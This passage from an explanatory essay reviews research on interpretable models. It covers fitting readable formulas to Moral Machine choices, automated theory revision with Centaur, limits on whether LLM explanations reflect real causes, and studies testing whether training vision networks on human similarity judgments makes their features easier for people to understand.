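They found a second feature, age, in the same way. When players had to choose between a man and a boy, 11% saved the man, while the model predicted 42%. Both features belonged to a list of six contrasts that the designers of the Moral Machine had built into the game without telling players. Agrawal and colleagues then added the whole list, including contrasts of sex, social status and fitness. The improvement from 76.3% to 77.1% therefore came partly from features the network helped to identify and partly from knowing how the game was made.

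The final model closes about three-quarters of the gap to the network. Neither could get close to 100% accuracy, because players disagree. If 78% of them save the woman, even a perfect model of the average player is wrong about the other 22%. The network's accuracy is only an estimate of the best possible accuracy, and a larger network might do slightly better.

### Why compare the theory with a network?

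It might seem simpler to look for the theory's largest errors in the data itself. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, explain why this works badly. On average,

(data − theory)² = (truth − theory)² + variance of the noise

Suppose a theory predicts that 70% of players will save the left side in a dilemma, and the true figure is 80%. If only ten players see this dilemma and five save the left side, the prediction looks 20 points too high when it is really 10 points too low. A network trained on millions of similar dilemmas might estimate 78%, which would correctly show the researcher that the prediction is too low. With millions of different dilemmas, the theory's largest apparent errors are especially likely to be noise.

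The largest mismatch in their data concerned a car heading for four people, with a dog and three cats on the other side. According to the records, over 99% of 649 players let the people die, while the theory and the network both predicted the opposite. Chance could hardly produce such a result with 649 players, so the records were probably wrong. A researcher who started with the largest mismatch would have tried to explain it.

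The network is a good guide only when its own errors are smaller than the noise. In the first study, networks did worse than the readable models on small samples and overtook them at about 100,000 decisions. A network can also leave out the same factors as the theory. Both models received only a description of the dilemma, so comparing them couldn't show, for example, that players in different countries choose differently.

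Comparing the model with the network suggested further patterns. For instance, players favoured people over animals less strongly when all the people were criminals. Agrawal and colleagues confirmed three such patterns in new, preregistered experiments, so these weren't just quirks of the original data.

### Automating the search

Collecting enough data to train a network and searching the network's successes for a pattern are the laborious parts of this procedure. In *Automated scientific minimization of regret*, Binz, Rmus and colleagues (2025) used existing AI models for both.

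For the first they used Centaur, which Binz, Akata and colleagues introduced in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025). Centaur is a version of Meta's language model Llama, trained further on written descriptions of 160 psychology experiments with more than ten million choices by about 60,000 people. For new participants, it typically gave a probability of 64% to the choice a person made, compared with 57% for models that psychologists had designed for the particular experiment. It did better than those models in all but one experiment. It also predicted choices in some kinds of experiment that it wasn't trained on, so researchers may not need to collect a large dataset for each new experiment.

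Binz, Rmus and colleagues tried it on an experiment in which people judged which of two products was better. Four experts had approved or disapproved of each product, and participants knew how reliable each expert was (90%, 80%, 70% and 60%). The three starting theories were each a few lines of computer code. One used take-the-best, one counted the experts equally, and one weighted them by reliability.

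The program fits a theory to each participant and picks out the choices that Centaur predicted clearly better than the theory did. It then prompts another language model, Qwen3-32B, with these choices and the code to produce an improved version. It repeats this five times without human input.

One of the best resulting models gives the most reliable expert extra weight. Suppose the experts start with weights of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. The last three weights add up to 2.1, so those experts can together outvote the first. If the model multiplies the first weight by 2.5, it becomes 2.25 and the other experts can no longer outvote the first, much as in take-the-best. The multiplier is fitted to each person, so a single model can cover people who rely on the best expert and people who weigh all four.

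Binz, Rmus and colleagues scored the models with the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which combines the errors with a penalty for each number fitted to the data, so lower scores are better. The final models averaged 80.72, and the best reached 71.73, compared with 72.5 for Centaur. If these are averages per participant, as they seem to be, guessing on all 96 choices would score 133. So a few lines of code could achieve most of the possible improvement over guessing, though the typical run still did worse than Centaur.

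The best score probably makes the model look better than it is. It comes from the most successful of 30 runs, and the language model had seen some of the choices that counted towards the score. The penalty covers only the fitted parameters, so it doesn't correct for five rounds of rewriting the code to suit the data. A test on participants whose choices played no part in the revisions would settle this.

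### Readable to whom, and about what?

Both groups of researchers call their final models interpretable, but neither study reports a test of whether people understand them. The Moral Machine model has about 28 weights. In the apartment-price experiments, people who saw eight weights predicted the model's output worse than people who saw none. A psychologist with time to study the 28 weights, the reader Agrawal and colleagues had in mind, could still learn a lot from them. In the automated version, the language model receives no instruction to keep its theory short or simple, and it may not write anything besides the code.

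These are also models of human choices, so they can show which considerations seem to sway people, but not how any machine decides. If a carmaker's network chose whom to save, a formula fitted to the choices of people playing an online game would not explain the network's choice.

If the carmaker let the formula make the decisions, anyone could understand them by looking up the weights, but the car would also act on the players' preferences about age, status and fitness. People could at least see those preferences and object. A lender that fitted a formula to its loan officers' past decisions would likewise copy their biases.

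Researchers could also apply the method to the network itself, by fitting a readable formula to its decisions and then studying the cases where the formula's predictions differ from them. AI-Interpret does something similar with its computed strategies. The formula would again be an explanation added afterwards, and it could be wrong about some decisions.

### Can an accurate model always be made readable?

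Reichman and colleagues argue that turning an accurate model into a readable one that is just as accurate can be too hard even for a computer. Their main example is essentially tallying with a cut-off. Suppose the lender knows many yes-or-no facts about each borrower and must work out which ones to count.

If the rule may give each fact any weight, a computer can quickly find weights that fit the records, if any exist. If every weight must be 0 or 1, as in a tallying rule, the problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast in every case, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. With 30 facts there are about a billion ways to choose which ones to count, and with 300 there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰. The lender could have an accurate formula with 300 awkward weights and know that an equally accurate tallying rule exists, but be unable to find it.

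Limiting a model's size causes the same difficulty, because deciding whether a model of a fixed size can fit a given set of records is also NP-hard. Even checking a network for a simple property, such as whether a higher income ever counts against a loan applicant, can be very hard.

The argument is correct but concerns the worst case. With 12 facts, a computer can try all 4,096 selections. Rules that people can read tend to use few facts, although someone still has to choose those few from a longer list. The lender also may not need the perfect rule. For example, Jung and colleagues' rounded point rules did as well as rules found by searching directly for the best points.

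Reichman and colleagues accept that some readable models are easy to learn, such as standard formulas for how people value money they will receive later, and they don't want researchers to stop looking for others. They conclude only that a readable model will probably take more computing than one that is merely accurate. The Moral Machine study fits this view, since the network needed only training, while the readable model also needed people to look through its errors.

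They also expect some loss of accuracy to be unavoidable as data accumulate, because simple models are less prone to overfitting but this advantage shrinks as samples grow. This is a more serious objection to Gigerenzer's claim that accuracy and readability needn't conflict, at least for problems that stay the same while data are collected. If conditions change, as he expects them to in most of life, old records lose their value and the usable sample never becomes very large.

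### Predicting a choice and explaining it

A readable model that predicts people's choices may still be wrong about why they make them. Wang (2026) makes this argument about large language models in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, distinguishing between predicting a choice, writing a plausible reason for it, and identifying what produced it. A language model can do the first two without the third. For example, it could predict that someone will refuse a bet and convincingly attribute the refusal to fear of losses, even if the person had a different reason.

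Wang wants researchers to say exactly what a model is supposed to explain before they credit it with an explanation. They should then find evidence that would look different if the explanation were plausible but wrong, and claim no more than they have tested. Suppose the proposed explanation is that people mind losses more than they like gains. A researcher could give one group $100 and offer them a coin toss to win or lose $100. Another group could choose between $100 for certain and a coin toss for $200 or nothing. The final amounts are the same, but only the first group faces a loss. The first group should refuse the bet more often if this explanation is right, whereas both groups should refuse equally often if people simply dislike risk.

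The argument also applies to short formulas. The Moral Machine model includes a feature for age, but players may save children because children have more years to live or because they are less responsible for crossing illegally. Either reason could produce the same weight. Agrawal and colleagues' follow-up experiments tested patterns on new choices, which is a step towards the evidence Wang asks for, but a confirmed pattern can still have several causes.

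Wang considers several replies. Some researchers think prediction matters more than explanation, and Wang has no objection as long as they call it prediction. Others point out that people also give unreliable reasons for their choices, as Nisbett and Wilson found. Wang answers that this is why psychologists check what people say about themselves, and that they should check what language models say about themselves too. A third reply is that a reason counts as an explanation if it helps the user. Wang accepts this for communicating with users, but not as a scientific claim about what caused the choice.

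It matters to the applicant whether the readable model makes the decision or only describes it. If the lender refuses her using a formula fitted to its loan officers' past choices, the formula gives the actual reason for her refusal, even if the officers think in a completely different way. But if a language model refuses her and gives her short time in her job as the reason, the lender should check that this was the reason before putting it in her refusal letter. It could change the eight months in her file to six years and see whether the model still refuses her.

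## Training vision models on human similarity judgments

A lender that doubts a model's explanation of a decision can change one fact in the applicant's file and see whether the decision changes. This is harder with a photograph, because the network receives a grid of pixels instead of named facts. Prototype networks are meant to help by showing which stored image parts a new photograph resembles, but people often can't see the resemblance. Some researchers therefore train the network's measure of similarity to match human judgments, and call the result a human-aligned model.

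They hope that the patterns such a model responds to will also make more sense to people. Hardly anyone had tested this until 2026, when two studies produced results that seem at first to conflict.

### Choosing the odd one out

Most of the judgments come from a task in which people see three pictures and choose the one least like the other two. If someone picks the dog out of a lizard, a fern and a dog, the lizard and the fern count as the closest pair. *Dimensions Underlying the Representational Alignment of Deep Neural Networks with Humans* (Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues, 2024) used 4.7 million such choices about 1,854 objects, from the public collection THINGS. The similarity of two objects is how often people keep them together when both are shown, whatever the third picture is.

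A network can do the same task. It turns each picture into a list of numbers, and the similarity S of two pictures is what you get by multiplying their lists item by item and adding up the results. For pictures i, j and k, the chance that the network keeps i and j together is

e^S(i,j) / (e^S(i,j) + e^S(i,k) + e^S(j,k))

Before training on human similarity judgments, one common network placed lizards close to some plants because they share colours, textures and backgrounds. Suppose its similarity scores are 2 for a lizard and a fern, 1 for the lizard and a dog, and 0 for the dog and the fern. It then pairs the lizard with the fern 67% of the time and with the dog only 24% of the time. If people pair the lizard with the dog, the penalty is −ln(0.245) = 1.41, and training adjusts the network's weights to reduce it. Raising the similarity of the lizard and the dog from 1 to 3 would increase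 the chance of pairing them from 24% to 71% and cut the penalty to 0.35.

What the network learns depends on which triplets people judged. In a fine-grained task, the pictures are nearly the same, and people decide which of two looks closer to a third. A coarse-grained task might show a buffalo, a spider and some grass. Most people would pair the buffalo with the spider because both are animals, even though they look nothing alike.

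A network can match people's fine-grained similarity judgments well but their coarse-grained ones poorly. Colin, Oliver and Serre, in *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?*, report scores for six well-known vision models. The models matched people's choices 84% to 88% of the time on NIGHTS, a collection of fine-grained judgments, but only 41% to 51% of the time on the coarse-grained THINGS judgments, where guessing would give 33%.

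No single set of distances can fully match people's judgments, because those judgments shift with context. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a dog, a canoe and a horse pulling a cart. A model with fixed distances picked the dog as the odd one out, since the other two pictures show vehicles. People who saw the three pictures next to a deer picked the canoe. Letting the distances change with context improved predictions of people's choices by up to 15%, and helped even with networks that some of the same researchers had already aligned with human judgments.

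### AligNet

Those networks came from AligNet, the best-known project of this kind. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, which appeared in *Nature* in November 2025. Google DeepMind (2025), where several of the researchers work, gave an example of the problem. A system may recognise hundreds of makes and models of car and still miss that cars and aeroplanes are both large metal vehicles.

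The THINGS judgments cover one picture per object, which is very little data for retraining a large network. Muttenthaler and colleagues therefore used them to turn an existing network into a "teacher", by learning a simple transformation of its lists of numbers that brought its choices closer to people's. The teacher agreed with people on 61.7% of new triplets. No model could exceed about 67%, because people often disagree with each other.

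The teacher then sorted the photographs of ImageNet into groups. The researchers drew triplets with two pictures from one group and one from another, and used the teacher to generate as many artificial judgments of them as they wanted. Other networks, the "students", learned to reproduce these judgments. They had to match the teacher's probabilities as well as its choices, so when people disagree about a triplet, the student's probabilities should also be split. The training also penalized students for moving far from their original weights, to preserve what they had already learned.

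To test the aligned networks, the researchers collected new judgments from 473 people. On coarse-grained triplets, the original networks agreed with the majority of people 36% to 57% of the time, and the aligned networks 66% to 69%. A typical person agreed with the majority 62% of the time. The aligned networks could exceed this because they were trained on average judgments, which don't reflect any one person's quirks. They also tended to be unsure about the triplets that people took longest over. When the networks had to learn new categories from a single example each, the aligned ones did better than the originals in 32 of 40 comparisons.

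The abstract says that the work paves the way toward "more robust, interpretable, and human-aligned" systems. In the Max Planck Society's *Artificial intelligence that mimics human thinking*, Klaus-Robert Müller, one of the researchers, calls it "an important step toward more interpretable, cognitively grounded AI". The article gives measurements of robustness, but its main text reports no test of interpretability. Participants judged which pictures were alike, and nobody had to predict what a network would do or describe what any part of it responded to. When an aligned network and a comparison network disagreed, every participant sided with the aligned one more often, but this too measures how closely the network resembles people. Like Pan and Zhang's definition, the claim of interpretability relies on that resemblance rather than on evidence that people understand the network.

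Mahner and colleagues identified the properties that best explained the odd-one-out choices of people and of a network. The 68 properties for people mostly had to do with meaning, such as being food, while the network's 70 were more often visual, such as being round or green, or a mixture of the two. Two raters judged the network's properties less interpretable than the human ones. In an earlier study of human judgments, 20 people looked at pictures arranged along each property and then placed new pictures quite accurately, so people can understand the properties behind their own judgments. These findings gave some reason to hope that training a network on human judgments would give it properties people can understand, but they didn't show that it would.

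### Breaking a network into features

Before anyone can test this, they need something inside the network to ask about. The obvious candidates are its individual units, but a unit often responds to several unrelated things, perhaps because the network has more patterns to store than it has units. Many researchers now use a sparse autoencoder to pull these patterns apart. This is a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild the first network's numbers from a few ingredients:

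numbers for one patch of the image ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + a₇₆₈₀d₇₆₈₀

Each d is a fixed pattern, and the a in front of it is how much of that pattern the patch contains. If the network describes a patch with 768 numbers, 7,680 patterns are available, but at most 38 of the a's can be nonzero. These patterns are the features in the tests below. Ideally, one of them responds only to turtle shells.

In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) applied the method to six networks, and the features accounted for between 71% and 90% of the variation in the networks' numbers. When they repeated the training from a different random start, only about half of the original features had a match in the new set for two of the networks, so the features people see are partly a product of the method. This had little effect on the results, because leaving out the features without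 a match changed no network's score by more than about three points.

### An older test that people could pass by elimination

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023), the largest earlier study, tested 767 individual units from nine networks with more than 1,900 participants. Participants saw pictures to which a unit responded strongly and others to which it responded weakly, then predicted which of two new pictures would produce the stronger response.

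When the examples were ordinary photographs, people were right about 80% of the time for every network. None of the newer networks did better than GoogLeNet, which was almost ten years old, and some of the latest did worse. Neither size nor more training data helped. Zimmermann and colleagues also ranked the networks by how closely their decisions resembled people's, and the more human-like ones were no easier to understand. The 80% figure overstates how well people understood the networks, because the new pictures were the most extreme available. Scores dropped sharply when the pictures were slightly less extreme.

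Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues showed that the test had a flaw. If all the weak examples show corn, and so does one of the two new pictures, a person can choose the other picture without knowing what the unit responds to. To measure the effect, the researchers replaced the strong examples with middling ones that contained almost no information. Without the flaw, people should then have been right half the time. They were right 60.0% of the time for the network ResNet-50 and 53.6% of the time for the network ViT-B/32.

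Zimmermann and colleagues had reported 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B/32. Measured from the new baselines, ResNet-50 gains 23 points and ViT-B/32 about 26, so Colin and colleagues say that the ranking reverses. That reversal depends on the correction method. ResNet-50 could gain at most 40 points and ViT-B/32 46.4, so as shares of the possible gain their results are nearly equal, at 58% and 57%. Under either method, differences of a few points on the old test mean very little. The finding that scale doesn't help is less certain than before, since seven of the nine networks have no baseline, but the control gives no reason to think that larger networks are easier to understand.

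### Clicking where a feature will respond

In the newer test, the participant gets three kinds of hints about a feature: an artificial image made to activate it as much as possible, nine photographs that activate it strongly, and a heat map for each photograph showing where the feature responds. The participant then sees a new photograph and, with no answer choices to eliminate, clicks on the spot where the feature should respond most.

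The score depends on the heat map of the new photograph. Let p be the share of the picture that is no hotter than the clicked spot, and m the share that is no hotter than the average. Then

score = 0.5 × p / m, if p is below m

score = 0.5 + 0.5 × (p − m) / (1 − m), otherwise

Suppose 70% of the picture is cooler than average. A click on a spot hotter than 94% of the picture scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.24 / 0.3 = 0.9, and a click on a spot hotter than 35% scores 0.5 × 0.35 / 0.7 = 0.25. The published figures are these scores times 100, so a result of 80 doesn't mean people were right 80% of the time.

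Colin, Oliver and Serre (2026), in *Does Human-Alignment Benefit Interpretability?*, a workshop paper from the machine learning conference ICLR, used the test on three networks: DINOv2, a widely used vision network that learned from images without labels; its successor, DINOv3; and a version of DINOv2 that other researchers had trained further on the fine-grained NIGHTS judgments. For each of 559 ImageNet photographs, the team tested the three features that mattered most to the network's classification. They recruited 162 people and kept the answers of 119 who passed the practice and attention checks.

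| Network | Agreement with NIGHTS judgments | ImageNet accuracy | Median click score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 86.8% | 84% | 71.2 |
| DINOv3 | 87.8% | 83.9% | 78.1 |
| DINOv2, aligned | 95.5% | 77% | 86.8 |

The aligned network did significantly better than both DINOv2 and DINOv3, which did not differ significantly from each other. This is the most direct evidence so far that making a model more human-like can make part of it easier to understand, because it compares a network with an altered version of itself that has the same design and original training. The researchers call it the first concrete evidence of such a benefit.

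Alignment also made the network less accurate, though. Its error rate on ImageNet rose from 16% to 23%, which is about 44% more mistakes. The AligNet results suggest that alignment need not reduce accuracy so much, but its researchers used different judgments and mostly different tests.

Colin, Oliver and Serre also noticed that the aligned network's features were more local, responding to small, well-defined areas and less to the whole scene. The artificial images that activated these features looked plainer too. They formed this impression by looking at examples and didn't measure it.

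### Six networks compared

The larger study, from May 2026, tested six networks and added a description test. Two are supervised networks, ViT-S and the larger ViT-B, which learned from photographs labelled with their contents. The other four are foundation models, general-purpose networks that others adapt to their own tasks. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images alone, while CLIP and SigLIP learned from images with text. All four are about the size of ViT-B. The analysis covers roughly 13,400 responses from 377 people.

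In the description test, people saw the same hints, wrote a short description of the feature, and said how confident they were. The researchers used a program that compares text with images to score how well each description fit the feature's nine photographs. Unrelated descriptions score about 0.19, and the best about 0.35. The researchers also measured how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature were.

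| Network | Click score | Fit of descriptions | Agreement between people | Confidence, 1 to 5 | Coarse-grained alignment | Fine-grained alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 | 47.5% | 85.2% |
| ViT-B | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 | 50.6% | 83.9% |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 | 41.9% | 86.8% |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 | 43.3% | 87.8% |
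| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 | 50.7% | 83.5% |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 | 40.8% | 85.1% |

Every foundation model scored below ViT-B on clicks and on both description scores. People's confidence did not predict these scores. They were most confident about DINOv2, which came last on clicks and agreement. Asking them whether its features made sense would therefore have given the wrong answer, much as it did with the private lenders in Chromik and colleagues' study.

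It is less certain how far behind the foundation models are, because heat maps are estimates. When Colin and colleagues rescored all the clicks with maps from a different method, ViT-B scored 73.8, DINOv3 72.4 and CLIP 72.2, while ViT-S dropped to 69.2. DINOv2 and SigLIP were still clearly worse, at 64.9 and 57.8. So the click test shows a solid gap for those two models and perhaps only a small one for DINOv3 and CLIP.

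The choice of features to test may also have favored ViT-B. The model had been trained to sort photographs into named categories, and the researchers tested the features that mattered most for that task. Features that help to tell a turtle from a traffic light are likely to be things that people have words for.

The workshop's aligned DINOv2 scored 86.8, and ViT-B scores 86.0 here on nearly the same test. ViT-B is also slightly more accurate on ImageNet, at 78.9% against 77%. So an ordinary network trained without similarity judgments was about as easy to understand as the aligned one. Labels are human judgments too, and perhaps a network already learns from them much of what it could learn from triplets.

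### What goes with understandable features?

The researchers looked for properties that the easier networks share. The correlation between accuracy and the click score was −0.48, which is not significant for only six networks, and results on two other visual tasks were no more informative. It also made no difference whether a network relied on the same regions of a picture as people do.

Fine-grained alignment didn't help either. Its correlations with the three scores ran from −0.33 to −0.47 on the NIGHTS judgments and were close to zero or slightly positive on another set. Coarse-grained alignment correlated much more strongly, at 0.84 with clicks and 0.85 with the fit of descriptions. Locality, measured as how concentrated each heat map was, had the strongest correlations, at 0.91 with clicks, 0.99 with the fit of descriptions and 0.82 with agreement between people.

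The figures for coarse-grained alignment need some caution. The paper presents them as rank correlations, which compare only the order of the networks, but the published scores show that they are ordinary correlations. The rank correlation with clicks is 0.77, which six networks could produce by chance about one time in ten. The paper also gives 0.85 for the agreement between people's descriptions, but the scores in the table above give about 0.58. The 0.85 is probably a copying mistake, since it is the same as the figure for fit. On a second set of coarse-grained judgments, from the AligNet project, the correlations were between 0.6 and 0.71 and none was significant.

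The researchers calculated more than thirty correlations from these six networks, so one or two would probably look significant by chance. Individual pairs of networks don't always fit the pattern either. CLIP is much better aligned with coarse-grained judgments than DINOv3 (50.7% against 43.3%), but people clicked equally well on both. Colin and colleagues say that six networks are too few to separate properties that tend to occur together.

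### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Training on fine-grained judgments raised the click score by more than 15 points in the workshop study. In the larger study, networks with better fine-grained alignment were no easier to understand, though this is compatible with the workshop result.

The six networks all score between 83.5% and 87.8% on fine-grained alignment, while the aligned DINOv2 reached 95.5%. The range among the six is so narrow that comparing them could easily miss an effect of alignment. They also differ in training data, methods and much else, which could hide an effect too. Altering one network is a better way to test whether the training helps.

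It doesn't show why the training helped, however. The aligned features were also more local, and across the six networks locality correlated with how well people understood the features. Training on similarity judgments may have helped only because it made features more local. A feature that responds to a beak is easier to understand than one that responds to a beak, some foliage and a blurred background, because you don't have to work out what those things have in common. This would be true even if people recognised birds by the whole scene.

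If that is the reason, designers don't need the similarity judgments. DINOv3's training promotes local features directly, without such judgments. In the two studies, its click scores were seven to nine points higher than DINOv2's, while its ImageNet accuracy was almost identical. This is only weak evidence, because the smaller study found no significant difference between the two models and DINOv3 has other improvements that could have raised its scores. But locality describes where a feature responds, and is not a particularly human property.

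A better experiment would start with one network and train separate versions of it on fine-grained judgments, coarse-grained judgments, judgments with shuffled answers, and locality alone. If the shuffled version also became easier to understand, the gain would not come from the human judgments. Part of this experiment would take little work now, because the AligNet networks are publicly available. They were trained mainly to improve coarse-grained alignment, the approach recommended in the larger study. Neither of the 2026 studies included them.

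### Does the click test favour local features?

Another worry is that locality might matter only because of how the test works. A feature that responds to fog, for example, would respond almost everywhere in a foggy photograph, so its heat map would vary only slightly. Someone who understood the feature perfectly would still have to click somewhere, and would score about 0.5 on average, the same as someone who understood nothing. If the feature responded to beaks instead, understanding it would be enough to score close to 1.

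The larger study left out features active in more than 10% of all image patches. This removes the most diffuse features, but fog is rare, so a fog feature could pass the filter and still be active across all of every foggy picture.

The scoring formula itself doesn't inflate scores for local features. Random clicks score 0.75 − 0.5m on average. When a feature is spread evenly, m is about 0.5 and random clicks average 0.5, the level the researchers call chance. When it is concentrated in a tenth of the picture, m is about 0.9 and random clicks average 0.3.

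But participants don't click at random. The tested features are the ones that helped the network recognise what is in the photograph, so many of them are probably on the main object. A participant who ignored the hints and clicked on the middle of the turtle might do well, especially if most of the network's features are parts of objects. The instructions warned that a feature wasn't necessarily about the main object, but that doesn't show how well this strategy would work. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues exposed the flaw in the older test by giving people uninformative examples, but their paper reports no such control for the click test.

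This is why the description test is valuable. It doesn't require anyone to point at anything, and fog is as easy to describe as a beak. Scores on this test still rose with locality, so clicking alone can't explain the connection. The scoring has its own bias, because the program compares each description with small crops around the hottest point of each photograph, and a crop shows a beak better than it shows a landscape. But when the researchers repeated the scoring with whole photographs, the supervised networks still scored highest and SigLIP lowest.

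The fit score can also be high when the description is wrong. "Turtle" fits nine photographs of turtles very well, whether the feature responds to the shell, the head or the mud around the animal. Agreement doesn't solve this, since people can all make the same mistake. Good scores on both mean that people have found a plausible description that others would find too. To know whether it is correct, someone would have to use it to predict the feature's response to new pictures, which is closer to what the click test does.

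The evidence for locality isn't uniform either. A second measure, based on how well the heat maps compress, was related to all three scores in the expected direction, but the relationship was significant only for agreement. Zimmermann and colleagues had found no reliable link between concentrated responses and people's performance. They compared individual units, which can each respond to several things, and used the test that people could pass by elimination. These differences may explain the conflict, but nobody has run both tests on the same features.

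### Knowing a feature and knowing the decision

Even if the hopeful reading is right and people can learn exactly what each feature of an aligned network responds to, they would have only one of the abilities that make up interpretability. Colin, Oliver and Serre distinguish understanding the elements of a network from understanding how it computes a decision from them, and they acknowledge that they studied only the elements.

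To classify a photograph, the network combines many features from about 200 patches, and each feature counts for or against each of the 1,000 possible answers. Someone may therefore recognise the feature for a turtle's shell without knowing whether the shell or the muddy water decided the answer. Participants saw one feature at a time and were not asked to predict the network's answer, say what would change it, or judge whether it was wrong. The features also leave out up to 29% of the variation in the network's numbers, and that part may affect the answer too.

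The loan applicant is in a similar position. She understands nearly all of the three hundred facts the second lender has about her, but she can't tell why its network estimated her risk at 31%.
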